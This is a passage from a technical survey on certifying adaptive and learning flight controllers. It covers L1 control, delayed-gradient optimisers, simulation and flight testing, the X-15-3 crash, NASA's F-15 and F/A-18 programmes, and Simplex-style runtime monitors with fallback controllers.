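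For unknown but constant parameters, the theorem on delay guarantees that, for every delay below the margin of a certain linear loop, some adaptation gain and projection bound keep the system stable. An applicant must still show that the chosen values do so, which makes the theorem weaker than a reader may infer from the table.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the learning pointless. Their proof is short when there is one state variable. Write the plant as x′ = −a·x + u − θx, where a is chosen by the designer and θ is unknown. The L1 controller, with estimate θ̂ and filter cutoff k, is

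u′ = −k·(u − θ̂x)

The plant's equation shows that u − θx equals x′ + a·x. Substituting this and integrating gives, apart from a constant,

u = −k·x − k·a·∫x dt + k·∫(θ̂ − θ)·x dt

The first two terms contain no unknown parameter and form a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the simplest fixed controllers. Only the last term depends on learning. If all signals stay bounded, (θ̂ − θ)·x goes to zero, so the L1 controller converges to the PI controller. If the PI controller cannot keep the plant's signals bounded, neither can the L1 controller.

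The PI controller stabilises the unstable plant x′ = 2x + u, with a = 1, only if k is above 2, so an L1 controller with a cutoff of 1 fails however fast it learns. The L1-norm condition is stricter and requires a cutoff of at least about 3.7. Raising the cutoff further reduces the delay margin, from about 0.22 seconds at k = 4 to 0.13 seconds at k = 10, and no cutoff gives much more than 0.22 seconds. In this example, the linear loop in the delay theorem of Hovakimyan and colleagues is exactly the PI controller's loop.

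Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, compare the design with standard adaptive control on a simple plant. They conclude that the filter worsens performance and the bounds on the stability margins. They also warn that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the controller less robust to unmodelled dynamics.

The L1 research group at the University of Illinois called the claims of Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong" and published detailed rebuttals of both those claims and an earlier paper by Ortega and Panteley. But the two sides disagree less about the link with fixed controllers than their language suggests. Hovakimyan and colleagues, on the L1 side, had already shown in 2011 that the reference controller can take a form that does not depend on the unknown parameters. Ortega and Panteley also quote a paper in which the L1 group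 accepts that its controllers approximate a non-adaptive linear controller, but maintains that the two architectures are fundamentally different.

The algebra above does not depend on who is right about performance. It helps an applicant, who can learn a great deal about the L1 loop from the PI controller's standard margins. But it may also lead the certifier to ask why the applicant does not simply install the PI controller.

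### Learners that assume the plant has settled

Some learners use no model of the plant's dynamics. In feedback optimisation of a power grid, an algorithm adjusts the settings of generators or inverters to lower a cost, such as the deviation of voltages from their targets. It measures the voltages that result from each adjustment, so it does not have to solve the grid's equations. It needs only an estimate of how strongly each setting affects each voltage once the grid has settled.

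Suppose a voltage y settles at u + w, where u is the setting and w is the effect of changing demand. With the target at zero, the learner follows the gradient of ½y²:

u′ = −g·y

If the grid settled instantly, the error would decay as e^(−gt), and any positive learning rate g would be stable. A real grid oscillates on its way to the new voltage. If the oscillation has natural frequency ω and damping ratio ζ, then

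y″ + 2ζω·y′ + ω²·y = ω²·(u + w)

and the combined system is stable only if

g < 2ζω

For an oscillation with a period of 2 seconds and 5% damping, g must be below 0.31 per second. At g = 0.5, which a proof for the settled grid would allow, the oscillation doubles about every 8 seconds. At g = 0.1, the learner takes about 10 seconds to remove most of an error. The oscillation then dies out, though more slowly than it would without the learner.

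In this example, the natural oscillation decays as e^(−ζωt), so the limit on g is twice that decay rate. The learner must be slow compared with the grid's least damped motion, not with its typical response. An applicant should also leave a margin for changes in the grid. If a line failure makes the same adjustment move the voltage twice as far, the effective g doubles and a setting of 0.2 becomes unstable.

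For nonlinear plants, engineers use the same principle, called separation of time scales. A proof typically combines a Lyapunov function for the plant with one for the learner, then finds a learning rate low enough that the plant and learner don't disturb each other too much. Unfinished solvers had the opposite requirement, since the controller needed enough iterations per step to keep up with the plant.

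The Rohrs paper reports a related limit for adaptive control. Ioannou and Kokotovic had proved local stability with unmodelled dynamics, but only when those dynamics were much faster than the modelled part of the plant. The ratio of the two speeds affected the size of the stable region.

### Certificates for delayed gradients

An optimiser can also receive its gradients late, for example when several computers share the calculation. Plain gradient descent then needs a number of updates proportional to (d + 1)·κ, where κ is the curvature ratio. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) points out that this is no better than waiting for each gradient to arrive before taking the next step.

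Momentum normally reduces the dependence on κ to √κ. Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, prove that the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method both lose this advantage under any fixed delay, even if an engineer retunes them. They restore it by changing where the optimiser evaluates the gradient:

yₖ = xₖ + ν·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α·∇f(yₖ₋d) + β·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

Nesterov's method sets ν equal to β, which is below 1. DREAM sets ν to 2d + ½, so it evaluates the gradient well ahead of the current guess, which partly makes up for the delay. It also sets α = 1/(M²L) and β = 1 − 2/(M√κ), with M = 2d + 1. For quadratic costs and a delay of one step, a separate tuning has a certified rate of 1 − 1/(2√κ) for every κ.

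With κ = 1,000, this rate reduces the error 1,000-fold in about 430 updates, compared with about 6,900 for delayed gradient descent. At 20 microseconds per update, that is 8.7 ms instead of 138 ms, so only the momentum method could meet a 10 ms deadline. This estimate excludes the starting factor, which an applicant would have to include.

For general strongly convex costs, DREAM's certified rate is 1 − c/(M√κ), for any c below 2/3, but only if the curvature ratio κ is above a threshold. The proven threshold grows as M⁸, which is 6,561 for a delay of one step and 390,625 for two, each multiplied by a constant. Many small control problems have a lower κ, so this theorem may not cover them. The bound on the starting factor is also large, growing as M⁵κ².

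Numerical certificates can fill this gap. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues describe several methods that extend integral quadratic constraints to delayed gradients and use semidefinite programming to search for a proof. Each certificate holds for one delay and one curvature ratio, which is enough for a controller whose problem does not change. A learner that changes the curvature would need a certificate for the whole range of ratios.

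The DREAM theorem also assumes a fixed delay, but real network delays vary. In experiments, DREAM kept its advantage when Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tuned it for an upper limit on the delay rather than its actual value, but they did not prove this. For plain gradient descent, they credit Choi, Choi and Seok with convergence results that cover randomly varying delays. Their journal-length analysis, *Non-ergodic linear convergence property of the delayed gradient descent* (2023), starts from a fixed delay. An applicant can often make the delay constant by time-stamping every gradient and holding early arrivals until the longest permitted delay has passed. The optimiser then runs more slowly than the network would usually allow, but the delay meets the theorem's assumption.

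## Testing adaptive controllers in simulation and in flight

Engineers can calculate limits only for the delays and lags they included in the model. Tests can reveal other delays and lags because each stage of testing replaces part of the model with real equipment.

### From the desktop to the aircraft

*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) ranks the types of simulation by how closely they match the aircraft. The table follows that order and ends with flight.

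| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal about a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | Nothing | Whether the rule learns at all, and how noise affects it |
| Nonlinear simulation | Nothing, but the model includes detailed aerodynamics and structural motion | Learning rates that cause oscillation |
| Flight computer in the loop | The computer | Updates that miss their deadline |
| Hardware in the loop | Cockpit controls, sensors and sometimes actuators | Parameters that drift because of slack, noise or slow actuators |
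| Piloted simulator | The pilot as well | Pilot and learner adapting to each other |
| Flight | Everything | The effects of real turbulence, vibration and noise on learning |

For desktop testing, Jacklin suggests an artificial aircraft model with a single, known set of correct parameters, so that engineers can check whether the learner finds them. They cannot check this on a real aircraft if many parameter settings fit the data. Detailed nonlinear simulation comes next because it is usually the only place to find a learning rate that is fast but does not cause oscillation. Engineers mostly find this rate by trial and error. Jacklin objects that these trial-and-error tests have no predefined values and are hard to repeat on the aircraft.

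The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, shows why it matters to test adaptive controllers on real hardware. One of the three aircraft had a controller called the MH-96, which raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep this oscillation small. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), engineers had studied the design on analogue computers and flown a similar system on an F-101 fighter. Several problems appeared only when they connected the electronics to a full-size working copy of the X-15's controls.

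One problem was that the linkages had much more slack than those on the F-101. The slack absorbed small movements, so the oscillation that should have limited the gain did not appear. The gain drifted too high, and the controls shook when a larger movement took up the slack. With a fixed controller, slack makes control less precise but cannot change the gain. The engineers slowed the servos to match the control surfaces and made the gain fall faster once shaking began.

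In a piloted simulator, both the algorithm and the pilot learn. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues point out in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* that the pilot is also an adaptive controller, so they recorded how pilots changed their stick movements after a failure.

Before testing a learning algorithm in flight, engineers can check the simulation by flying only the fixed controller it builds on. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, Miller found good agreement between simulation and flight for such a controller on NASA's F/A-18 test aircraft. This makes it easier to trace any new discrepancy that appears after engineers switch on the learning algorithm.

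### Choosing test cases for a learner with a memory

A learning controller's response depends on the data it has already learned from, whereas a fixed controller without internal memory always responds the same way to the same measurements. In the parameter-drift example, an immediate manoeuvre produces a prediction error of 0.1, but the same manoeuvre after eight minutes of straight flight produces an error of about 30.

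Engineers cannot test every history, because even six types of manoeuvre give about 60 million possible sequences of ten. But the past can affect the future only through the current state of the plant, the learned parameters and the optimiser's memory, so an engineer can set these directly at the start of a run instead of flying through the history that produced them. For the pitch controller with a learned gain between 2 and 9, an engineer would start runs at 2, at 9 and at values in between, and repeat each with different gusts and failures.

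This method can produce false alarms, because some starting combinations may never occur in service. If a run fails, the engineer must check whether any real history leads to that combination. Some tests should therefore use complete histories, especially repeated manoeuvres, the same manoeuvres in a different order, and long quiet periods followed by a sudden demand.

Jacklin adds that a learner should behave predictably given the same starting conditions and inputs. To reproduce a failure, engineers must therefore record the learner's complete internal state as well as the aircraft's motion. Jacklin also notes that a controller may need to be restarted in flight. If a restart erases what the controller has learned about a damaged aircraft, it must relearn this during the emergency, so the tests should include in-flight restarts.

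The number of runs needed to cover a grid of starting values grows quickly with the number of parameters. With five values per parameter, three parameters require 125 runs and ten require almost 10 million. Jacklin describes a NASA tool called RASCLE that searches for failures instead of covering the whole grid. From each simulated case, it moves in the direction in which stability falls fastest, which is meant to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible. Another NASA method groups the results automatically and identifies the parameter ranges that matter most.

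### How many failure-free runs are enough

Searching for failures helps engineers improve the design but does not show them how often it will fail in service. To estimate that rate, they need independent runs with conditions drawn at random, in proportion to how often each would occur in operation.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would therefore pass a 3,000-run test about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 3,000 runs without failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n runs without failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

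A single failure raises the number of runs required. To support the same limit of 1 in 1,000, the engineer would have to plan the test to allow one failure and complete about 4,740 runs. If the engineer changes the learning rule after a failure, the earlier runs no longer count as evidence about the new version.

Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹. If this is a rate per flight hour, demonstrating it by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate those hours in about four months. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft, and an error in the model would affect every run.

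Learning also makes it harder to obtain independent runs. Suppose an aircraft performs 100 manoeuvres on each of 30 flights, and the learner starts afresh before each flight. If failure depends mainly on how the parameters develop during a flight, these 3,000 manoeuvres amount to only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the probability of failure is 9.5% per flight.

### The loss of X-15-3

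The third X-15 (X-15-3) first flew with the MH-96 adaptive controller on 20 December 1961. In a 1971 report, NASA praised the controller's nearly constant response across very different flight conditions and its damping of oscillations early in re-entry. On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and the pitch controller was using all their available movement. Large signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose further.

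The aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the first and, as of 2014, only crew loss in an adaptively controlled aircraft or spacecraft.

The sequence began with an experiment in the right wingtip. According to NASA (2015), its motor had flown on the X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, but in the thin air higher up, its high-voltage component caused electrical arcing. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

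| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing disturbs the electrical system, and continues for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre exceeds its limits, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters used at high altitude |
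| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Much of this had nothing to do with adaptation. Managers had not required tests of the experiment under flight conditions. Adams's main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests he responded as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers repeatedly told him the flight looked good, although they had evidence of malfunctions. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

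The MH-96 adaptive system contributed to the loss of the aircraft in two ways. First, it engaged the thrusters automatically based on its gain, which electrical noise could lower. Barshi and colleagues describe the thrusters as intermittent and say that Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. Second, the MH-96's oscillation after the spin prevented recovery from the dive. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to structural loads from the oscillating surfaces. NASA's 1971 report puts more weight on the loss of damping, which allowed the aircraft's own motion to continue until it exceeded the structural limits. Evidence indicates that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

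A limit on actuator speed can make a loop that is stable for small movements unstable for large ones. The X-15's tail surfaces moved at up to 26 degrees per second. At one cycle every two seconds, they could follow a command of ±5 degrees almost exactly. With a command of ±20 degrees, they would move only ±13 degrees and lag by about 50 degrees of phase. In describing-function analysis, engineers replace the actuator with a gain and a phase lag that depend on the amplitude, then look for amplitudes at which an oscillation would sustain itself. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later accident review, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the X-15's oscillation.

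### Could a modern controller have saved it?

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the flight with either a reconstruction of the MH-96 or a modern adaptive controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as the right tail surface losing 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the simulation. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path and entered a spin. With the modern controller, the aircraft completed the flight almost as well as it had without the failure, although its control surfaces were often at or near their limits.

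The modern controller has a fixed part, designed at ten points along the planned flight path, and a learned correction. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from saturated actuators and learns only from the rest. The learning rule also limits the size of the learned parameters. The stability proof uses a linear approximation of the aircraft's motion about the planned path.

The simulation by Dydek and colleagues does not support their broad conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. They reconstructed the accident from radio transcripts, and their model reproduced neither the excessive wing rocking nor Adams's recovery from the spin. In the real flight, the arcing stopped shortly before Adams reported the spin, but the simulated loss of control effectiveness was permanent. The modern system also used more measurements and a better fixed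 controller. Since the paper compares only the complete systems, it does not show how much of the improvement came from learning.

### Neural networks on the F-15

From 1999 to 2009, NASA and Boeing tested neural networks on a modified F-15 in the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) programme. The programme began with networks trained before flight, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026). From 2003, a network updated its estimates of the aircraft's behaviour in the air, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. A network that learned in flight first adjusted the control commands in the second phase, with flights from 2006 to 2008.

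Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a test of the second design. The network for pitch control had seven weights and updated them 80 times a second, with leakage that grew with the error. The engineers set its dead zones to 120% of the error observed in simulated manoeuvres without a failure, and put fixed limits on the weights.

Researchers simulated damage by changing how the canards, small wings in front of the main wings, responded to the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. They multiplied this response by a factor that was normally 1, and increasingly negative values made the aircraft less stable. The feedback had to hold the pitch motion steady, so the danger was too little gain. The table, calculated from Bosworth's margins in decibels, shows how far the gain could fall before the loop became unstable.

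| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, without learning | With learning | Phase margin, without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The network therefore restored much of the stability that the simulated damage had removed. However, the engineers calculated each margin in the table for a frozen version of the controller, with the weights fixed at their average values during a frequency sweep. In this manoeuvre, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency.

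The sweep also changed the weights, because the aircraft could not keep up with high-frequency commands and the network learned from the resulting error. When the pilot repeated the sweep with a multiplier of −1.5, one weight reached its lower limit. The loop gain rose further, which improved tracking but reduced the margin against high-frequency instability. A resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that continued growth could eventually have excited structural vibration. Sudden manoeuvres after a real failure could have a similar effect on the weights.

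According to Emami and colleagues, results for control surface faults ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional roll oscillations in which the pilot's corrections reinforced the motion. Engineers later changed the network's inputs and learning rule, and the revised design performed much better in tests.

### Why NASA turned to simpler controllers

NASA began the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control (IRAC) project in 2009. Emami and colleagues link the project to two lessons from the F-15: the design was complex, and it behaved unpredictably in unexpected conditions. Schaefer and colleagues add that NASA wanted simple but effective learning rules because such rules might need much less testing.

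With five test values per parameter, the F-15's seven pitch weights would require 78,125 combinations. The simplest IRAC controller had one learned parameter for pitch and one for roll, or 25 combinations. Schaefer and colleagues flew three versions on an F/A-18:

- The simplest version had a basic learning rule.
- The second normalised the learning rate and added a damping term to prevent excessive adaptation during fast manoeuvres.
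- The most complex version also learned one disturbance per axis, for a total of four parameters.

The pilots lined up a mark on the head-up display with the wingtip of an aircraft ahead and held it there. In one simulated failure, moving the stick sideways also commanded pitch. The most complex version of the adaptive controller improved the handling from Level 2, where the pilot has to compensate for deficiencies, to Level 1, which is satisfactory. Performance generally improved as the engineers added complexity. Only three pilots evaluated this failure, and only two evaluated the other, in which a tail surface froze in place.

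In 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 to test the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System (SLS) rocket. Another control system made the aircraft pitch at the same rate as the rocket and reproduced the rocket's attitude errors. The aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, including extreme ones. In cases with simulated fuel slosh and structural vibration, small phase differences between simulation and flight made the adaptive gain oscillate.

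University of Illinois researchers also tested an L1 adaptive controller on a Learjet operated by Calspan, a US flight-test company. The jet's computer can make it handle like a damaged aircraft while a safety pilot stands ready to take over. This makes severe failures less dangerous to test, but the airframe is still intact, as it was in the F-15 and F/A-18 tests. Real damage could also weaken the structure and disturb the sensors the controller relies on.

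### Using flight data to check a proof

X-15-3 completed 64 flights with the MH-96 adaptive controller before it was lost on the next one. Even if those flights were independent and flown under the same conditions, 64 flights without a loss show only, at 95% confidence, that the loss rate is below about 1 in 22 flights. A good record can also provide little evidence about learning if the adaptive gain hardly changed, as on the Artemis I flight.

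Flight recordings are more useful for checking the assumptions behind a stability proof. The example claim for the pitch controller assumes that gusts accelerate the pitch by at most 1 degree per second squared. At 100 measurements a second, a one-hour flight provides 360,000 measurements to check against this limit. They are not independent, but one reliable measurement above the limit refutes the assumption, even if the aircraft flew perfectly.

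Suppose the recordings show a gust of 1.2 degrees per second squared. With the limit raised to that value, the proof still shows that the deviation stays below 7.8 degrees, within the allowed 8. But the bound on the deviation after 8 seconds rises from 1.48 to 1.75 degrees, above the claimed 1.5. The applicant would have to relax the recovery claim, improve the controller or restrict the aircraft to calmer air.

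## Monitoring the learner in operation and switching to a fallback

Flight recordings cannot show that an assumption will hold on every later flight. An applicant can therefore add a monitor that checks the system in operation and takes control away from the learner before the aircraft reaches a safety limit. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has four parts:

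- an unproven controller, here the learner, which normally has control
- a proven fallback controller, which is simpler and usually performs less well
- a monitor that observes the plant and the learner
- a switching rule that decides which controller's output reaches the actuators

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard written mainly for drones, adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor and the fallback use it.

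The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. US Air Force F-16s carry a system that flies a recovery manoeuvre when a crash is imminent and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

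### Setting the switching threshold

The design starts with the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the plant back without breaking a limit. Take the plant from the discounting example, whose next state is 1.2 times the current state plus the input. Suppose the actuator can supply inputs between −2 and 2, and the fallback applies −0.3 times the state within those limits. At a state of 10, the full input of −2 just stops the growth, so the fallback can recover any state between −10 and 10.

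The monitor has to act earlier because switching takes time. Suppose the learner has settled on the controller that makes the state grow by a factor of 1.076 per step, and up to five steps pass between the last check below the threshold and the fallback's first input. The state can grow by a factor of 1.076⁵ ≈ 1.44 in that time, so the threshold can be at most 10/1.44 ≈ 6.9.

This threshold is safe only if the learner keeps behaving as it did before. A faulty learner could push outwards with the full input of 2, which would take even a state of zero to 14.9 in five steps, so no threshold would be low enough. If switching took at most three steps, a threshold of about 1.6 would work. A limiter could also restrict the learner's input to ±0.5 and leave the full range to the fallback. A threshold of about 2.5 would then work with five steps of delay.

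With several state variables, engineers usually describe the recoverable region as an ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ 1, where P is a matrix and xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function. For physical limits of the form aᵀx ≤ 1, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) tests whether the ellipsoid stays within each limit by checking that aᵀP⁻¹a is at most 1. Software can then search for the largest ellipsoid that passes.

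The largest region may include states from which recovery is very slow. In the example, the fallback needs 6 steps to bring a state of 8 below 5, but 22 steps from 9.9. If the applicant has promised recovery within 10 steps, the usable limit is 9 and the threshold falls from 6.9 to 6.2. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, include such a deadline in the search by requiring the Lyapunov function to fall by a minimum fraction at each step. For example, to cut a deviation to 2% in 50 steps, the function has to fall by about 14.5% per step.

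Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to check the general argument for Simplex. The applicant has to prove three things:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback can already take over.
2. Whatever the learner does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition has failed by the end, the fallback can still take over.
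3. From any state in which the fallback can take over, it keeps the system safe indefinitely.

The proof treats the learner as a black box, so it remains valid when the learner's parameters are updated. The applicant needs only a bound on how far the plant's state can change between checks.

In one of the paper's examples, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance D behind. Suppose D is 20 metres, the follower can be up to 10 m/s faster than the leader and brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The follower can close 5 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, so the threshold should be 20 + 5 + 25 = 50 metres. The formula printed in the paper gives 44.75 metres, less than the 45 needed with no delay at all, because it includes braking during the delay. An applicant should therefore rederive each threshold, even if the general theorem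 has a machine-checked proof.

### What to monitor besides the plant's state

A monitor that observes only the plant's state can miss a learner that is getting worse without visibly affecting the plant, as in the parameter-drift example. Monitoring several signals together gives earlier warning.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov value of the plant's state | The plant is approaching the edge of the recoverable region | Bad parameters that have not yet affected the motion |
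| Size and speed of the parameters | Drift, or a gain that keeps rising | Wrong values within the normal range |
| Prediction error | A sudden change in the plant or a sensor | Slow drift |
| Excitation of the data | The learner has too little information to correct its parameters | Varied data from a faulty sensor |

The monitor cannot compute the Lyapunov function from the regression proof, because that function measures the distance to the true parameters, which are unknown. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) instead uses several Lyapunov-like functions to detect different ways learning can diverge. It describes the stability of learning as a heuristic measure of reliability, which is weaker than a proof.

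The monitor can check excitation by multiplying each recent feature vector by its own transpose, adding up the resulting matrices and finding the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. If two features both equal 1 for 100 updates, the eigenvalues are 200 and 0. The zero eigenvalue means the learner cannot use these data to estimate the two parameters separately.

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues monitored both the incoming data and the learner in a simulator of NASA's F-15. They fitted a boundary around 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight, then simulated two failures: a tail surface locked at 3 degrees and the loss of half an aileron. The novelty score rose after both failures, and rose more after the aileron failure. They propose blocking abnormal data before it reaches the network and unsafe gains before they reach the controller.

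Blocking unsafe gains protects the aircraft, but filtering out abnormal data can remove what the network was meant to learn from, because data from a damaged aircraft are abnormal by definition. A novelty alarm should therefore trigger a sensor check before the system discards the data.

### Freezing, resetting and rolling back

The system can also respond to an alarm by freezing the learner's parameters at their current values, resetting them to their values before the flight, or restoring a copy saved earlier in the flight.

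Freezing is safe only if the current parameters stabilise the current plant. In the earlier example x′ = 2x − g·x, the gain g has to exceed 2. If an alarm freezes g at 1.5 while it is still rising, the error doubles every 1.4 seconds, although further learning would have stabilised the loop. The system must also freeze the parameters themselves, because if it only blocks new gradients, the optimiser's momentum will keep moving them.

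Resetting restores values that engineers checked before the flight, but it discards everything learned since. Suppose the same learner, with the rule g′ = 0.01·x², has stabilised the plant and the error is 0.1 degrees. If an alarm then resets the gain to 0, the error climbs to 20 degrees in about three seconds before the learner regains control.

Rolling back to a saved copy of the parameters works if they went wrong recently. In the drift example, however, restoring a copy saved one minute before the burst would only reduce the parameter error from 9.93 to 9.88. Bringing the error below 1 would require a copy from the first ten seconds of the straight flight. After sudden damage, a saved copy is out of date because it fits the undamaged aircraft. A rollback also has to restore the optimiser's memory, since momentum from the later run could push the restored parameters away again.

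Resets and rollbacks can also invalidate the stability proof. The proof for the pitch controller holds only if the learned gain changes slowly. A sudden reset from 9 to 2 violates that condition, and a reset slow enough to satisfy it would take minutes.

### Where the highest assurance is needed

The main argument for Simplex is that only the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the highest level of assurance. These parts can be small and fixed, so conventional methods apply to them. The ASTM standard presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to conventional assurance of the complex component, and notes that a manufacturer could then upgrade that component with little change to the approval.

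Brat and Pai (2023) disagree in part. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, written for NASA, they recommend that the monitored component remain subject to all the usual assurance obligations, because safety must be shown for the whole system and the component may interact with its monitor in unexpected ways.

The more often the fallback has to take over from the learner, the more reliable the proven monitor and fallback must be. Suppose the system may have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the fallback has to take over once in 1,000 hours, it and the monitor may together fail in at most one takeover in a million. If it has to take over ten times an hour, they may fail in at most one in 10 billion.

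The calculation also assumes that whatever disrupts the learner does not affect the monitor or fallback. Brat and Pai explicitly require this. A frozen airspeed sensor, for example, could break this assumption by feeding wrong data to all three.

### Switching back and false alarms

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control after a switch, according to Smolka and Stoller (2019). This design is simple, but one false alarm ends the benefit of learning for the rest of the flight. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a monitor that checks 100 times a second produces one about every 2.8 hours. The chance of completing an eight-hour flight without one is about 6%.

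The monitor could wait for three consecutive readings above the threshold, which would remove most alarms caused by random noise. But this would add two steps of delay, so the threshold in the example would have to fall from 6.9 to 6.0, closer to the states of normal operation. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) write in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* that the switching rule must guarantee safety and still use the complex controller as much as possible.

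Returning control to the learner can also cause repeated switching. Suppose the monitor does so once the fallback has reduced the state to 1. If the learner still makes the state grow by a factor of 1.076 per step, the fallback soon has to take over again, and the state swings between about 1 and almost 10 every 0.6 seconds. The state stays in the recoverable region but never settles, so the system cannot meet any claim about recovery time. Under the ASTM standard, designers should prevent both such frequent switching and harmful transients at each switch. They can limit the switching by locking the learner out after a few switches. Badly timed switching can also destabilise the plant even when both controllers are stable, as with gain scheduling.

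Hovakimyan (2025) describes a design in which learning continues while the fallback has control. The learner must then record the input that the fallback actually applied. Suppose the fallback applies −0.3 times the state, so the state shrinks to 90% of its size each step. If the learner instead recorded its own proposal of −0.124 times the state, it would estimate that the uncontrolled plant's state grows by 2.4% per step instead of 20%. A fallback that holds the plant very steady also provides little excitation, so the learner's parameters may drift before it regains control.

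### When the aircraft is damaged

Damage to the plant is the hardest case for Simplex, and it is also the best reason for learning in operation. Suppose damage halves the effect of every input in the example. No controller can then recover a state of 5 or more, so a threshold of 6.9 triggers the switch too late. Even near the target, the state now grows by 5% per step under the fallback. A learner that had doubled its gain to −0.6 would keep the damaged plant stable, but the monitor could still switch from it to the fallback, which cannot stabilize the plant.

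Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, argues that any certification for damaged aircraft needs assumptions about the damage, and that useful ones are almost impossible to state. For example, part of a wing surface may have come off cleanly, or it may still be flapping. Rushby compares a Simplex monitor to a guardrail and considers removing the monitor after damage so that the adaptive controller can use its full authority. But he argues that removing the monitor automatically would be impossible to certify, and that pilots would never remove it manually.

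Rushby had been more hopeful in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), which suggests that monitors derived from a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) could provide a certifiable way to enter an adaptive mode. Such a monitor may be simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that assessors can estimate the probability that it has no faults.

Wang and colleagues' RSimplex architecture adds an uncertainty monitor, which compares the plant's motion with what a model of the healthy plant predicts from the inputs actually applied. If the filtered difference exceeds what a healthy plant could produce, the system switches to a robust or adaptive fallback. The fallback keeps the damaged plant within a calculated distance of an ideal model, and the designers shrink the recoverable region by that distance. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitch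 motion, with a failure that tripled the uncertainty, the monitor detected 99.9% of failures within 0.2 seconds.

RSimplex addresses part of Rushby's objection, since the switchover follows a stated rule and a theorem covers what happens next. But the theorem holds only with known bounds on how much the damage changes the plant's motion, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators. It also assumes that each input keeps its normal effect, which excludes the halved inputs in the example above. Rushby considers damage assumptions like these very hard to state. The design also moves adaptation into the fallback, which has to be fully verified, so the applicant again has to certify an adaptive controller.

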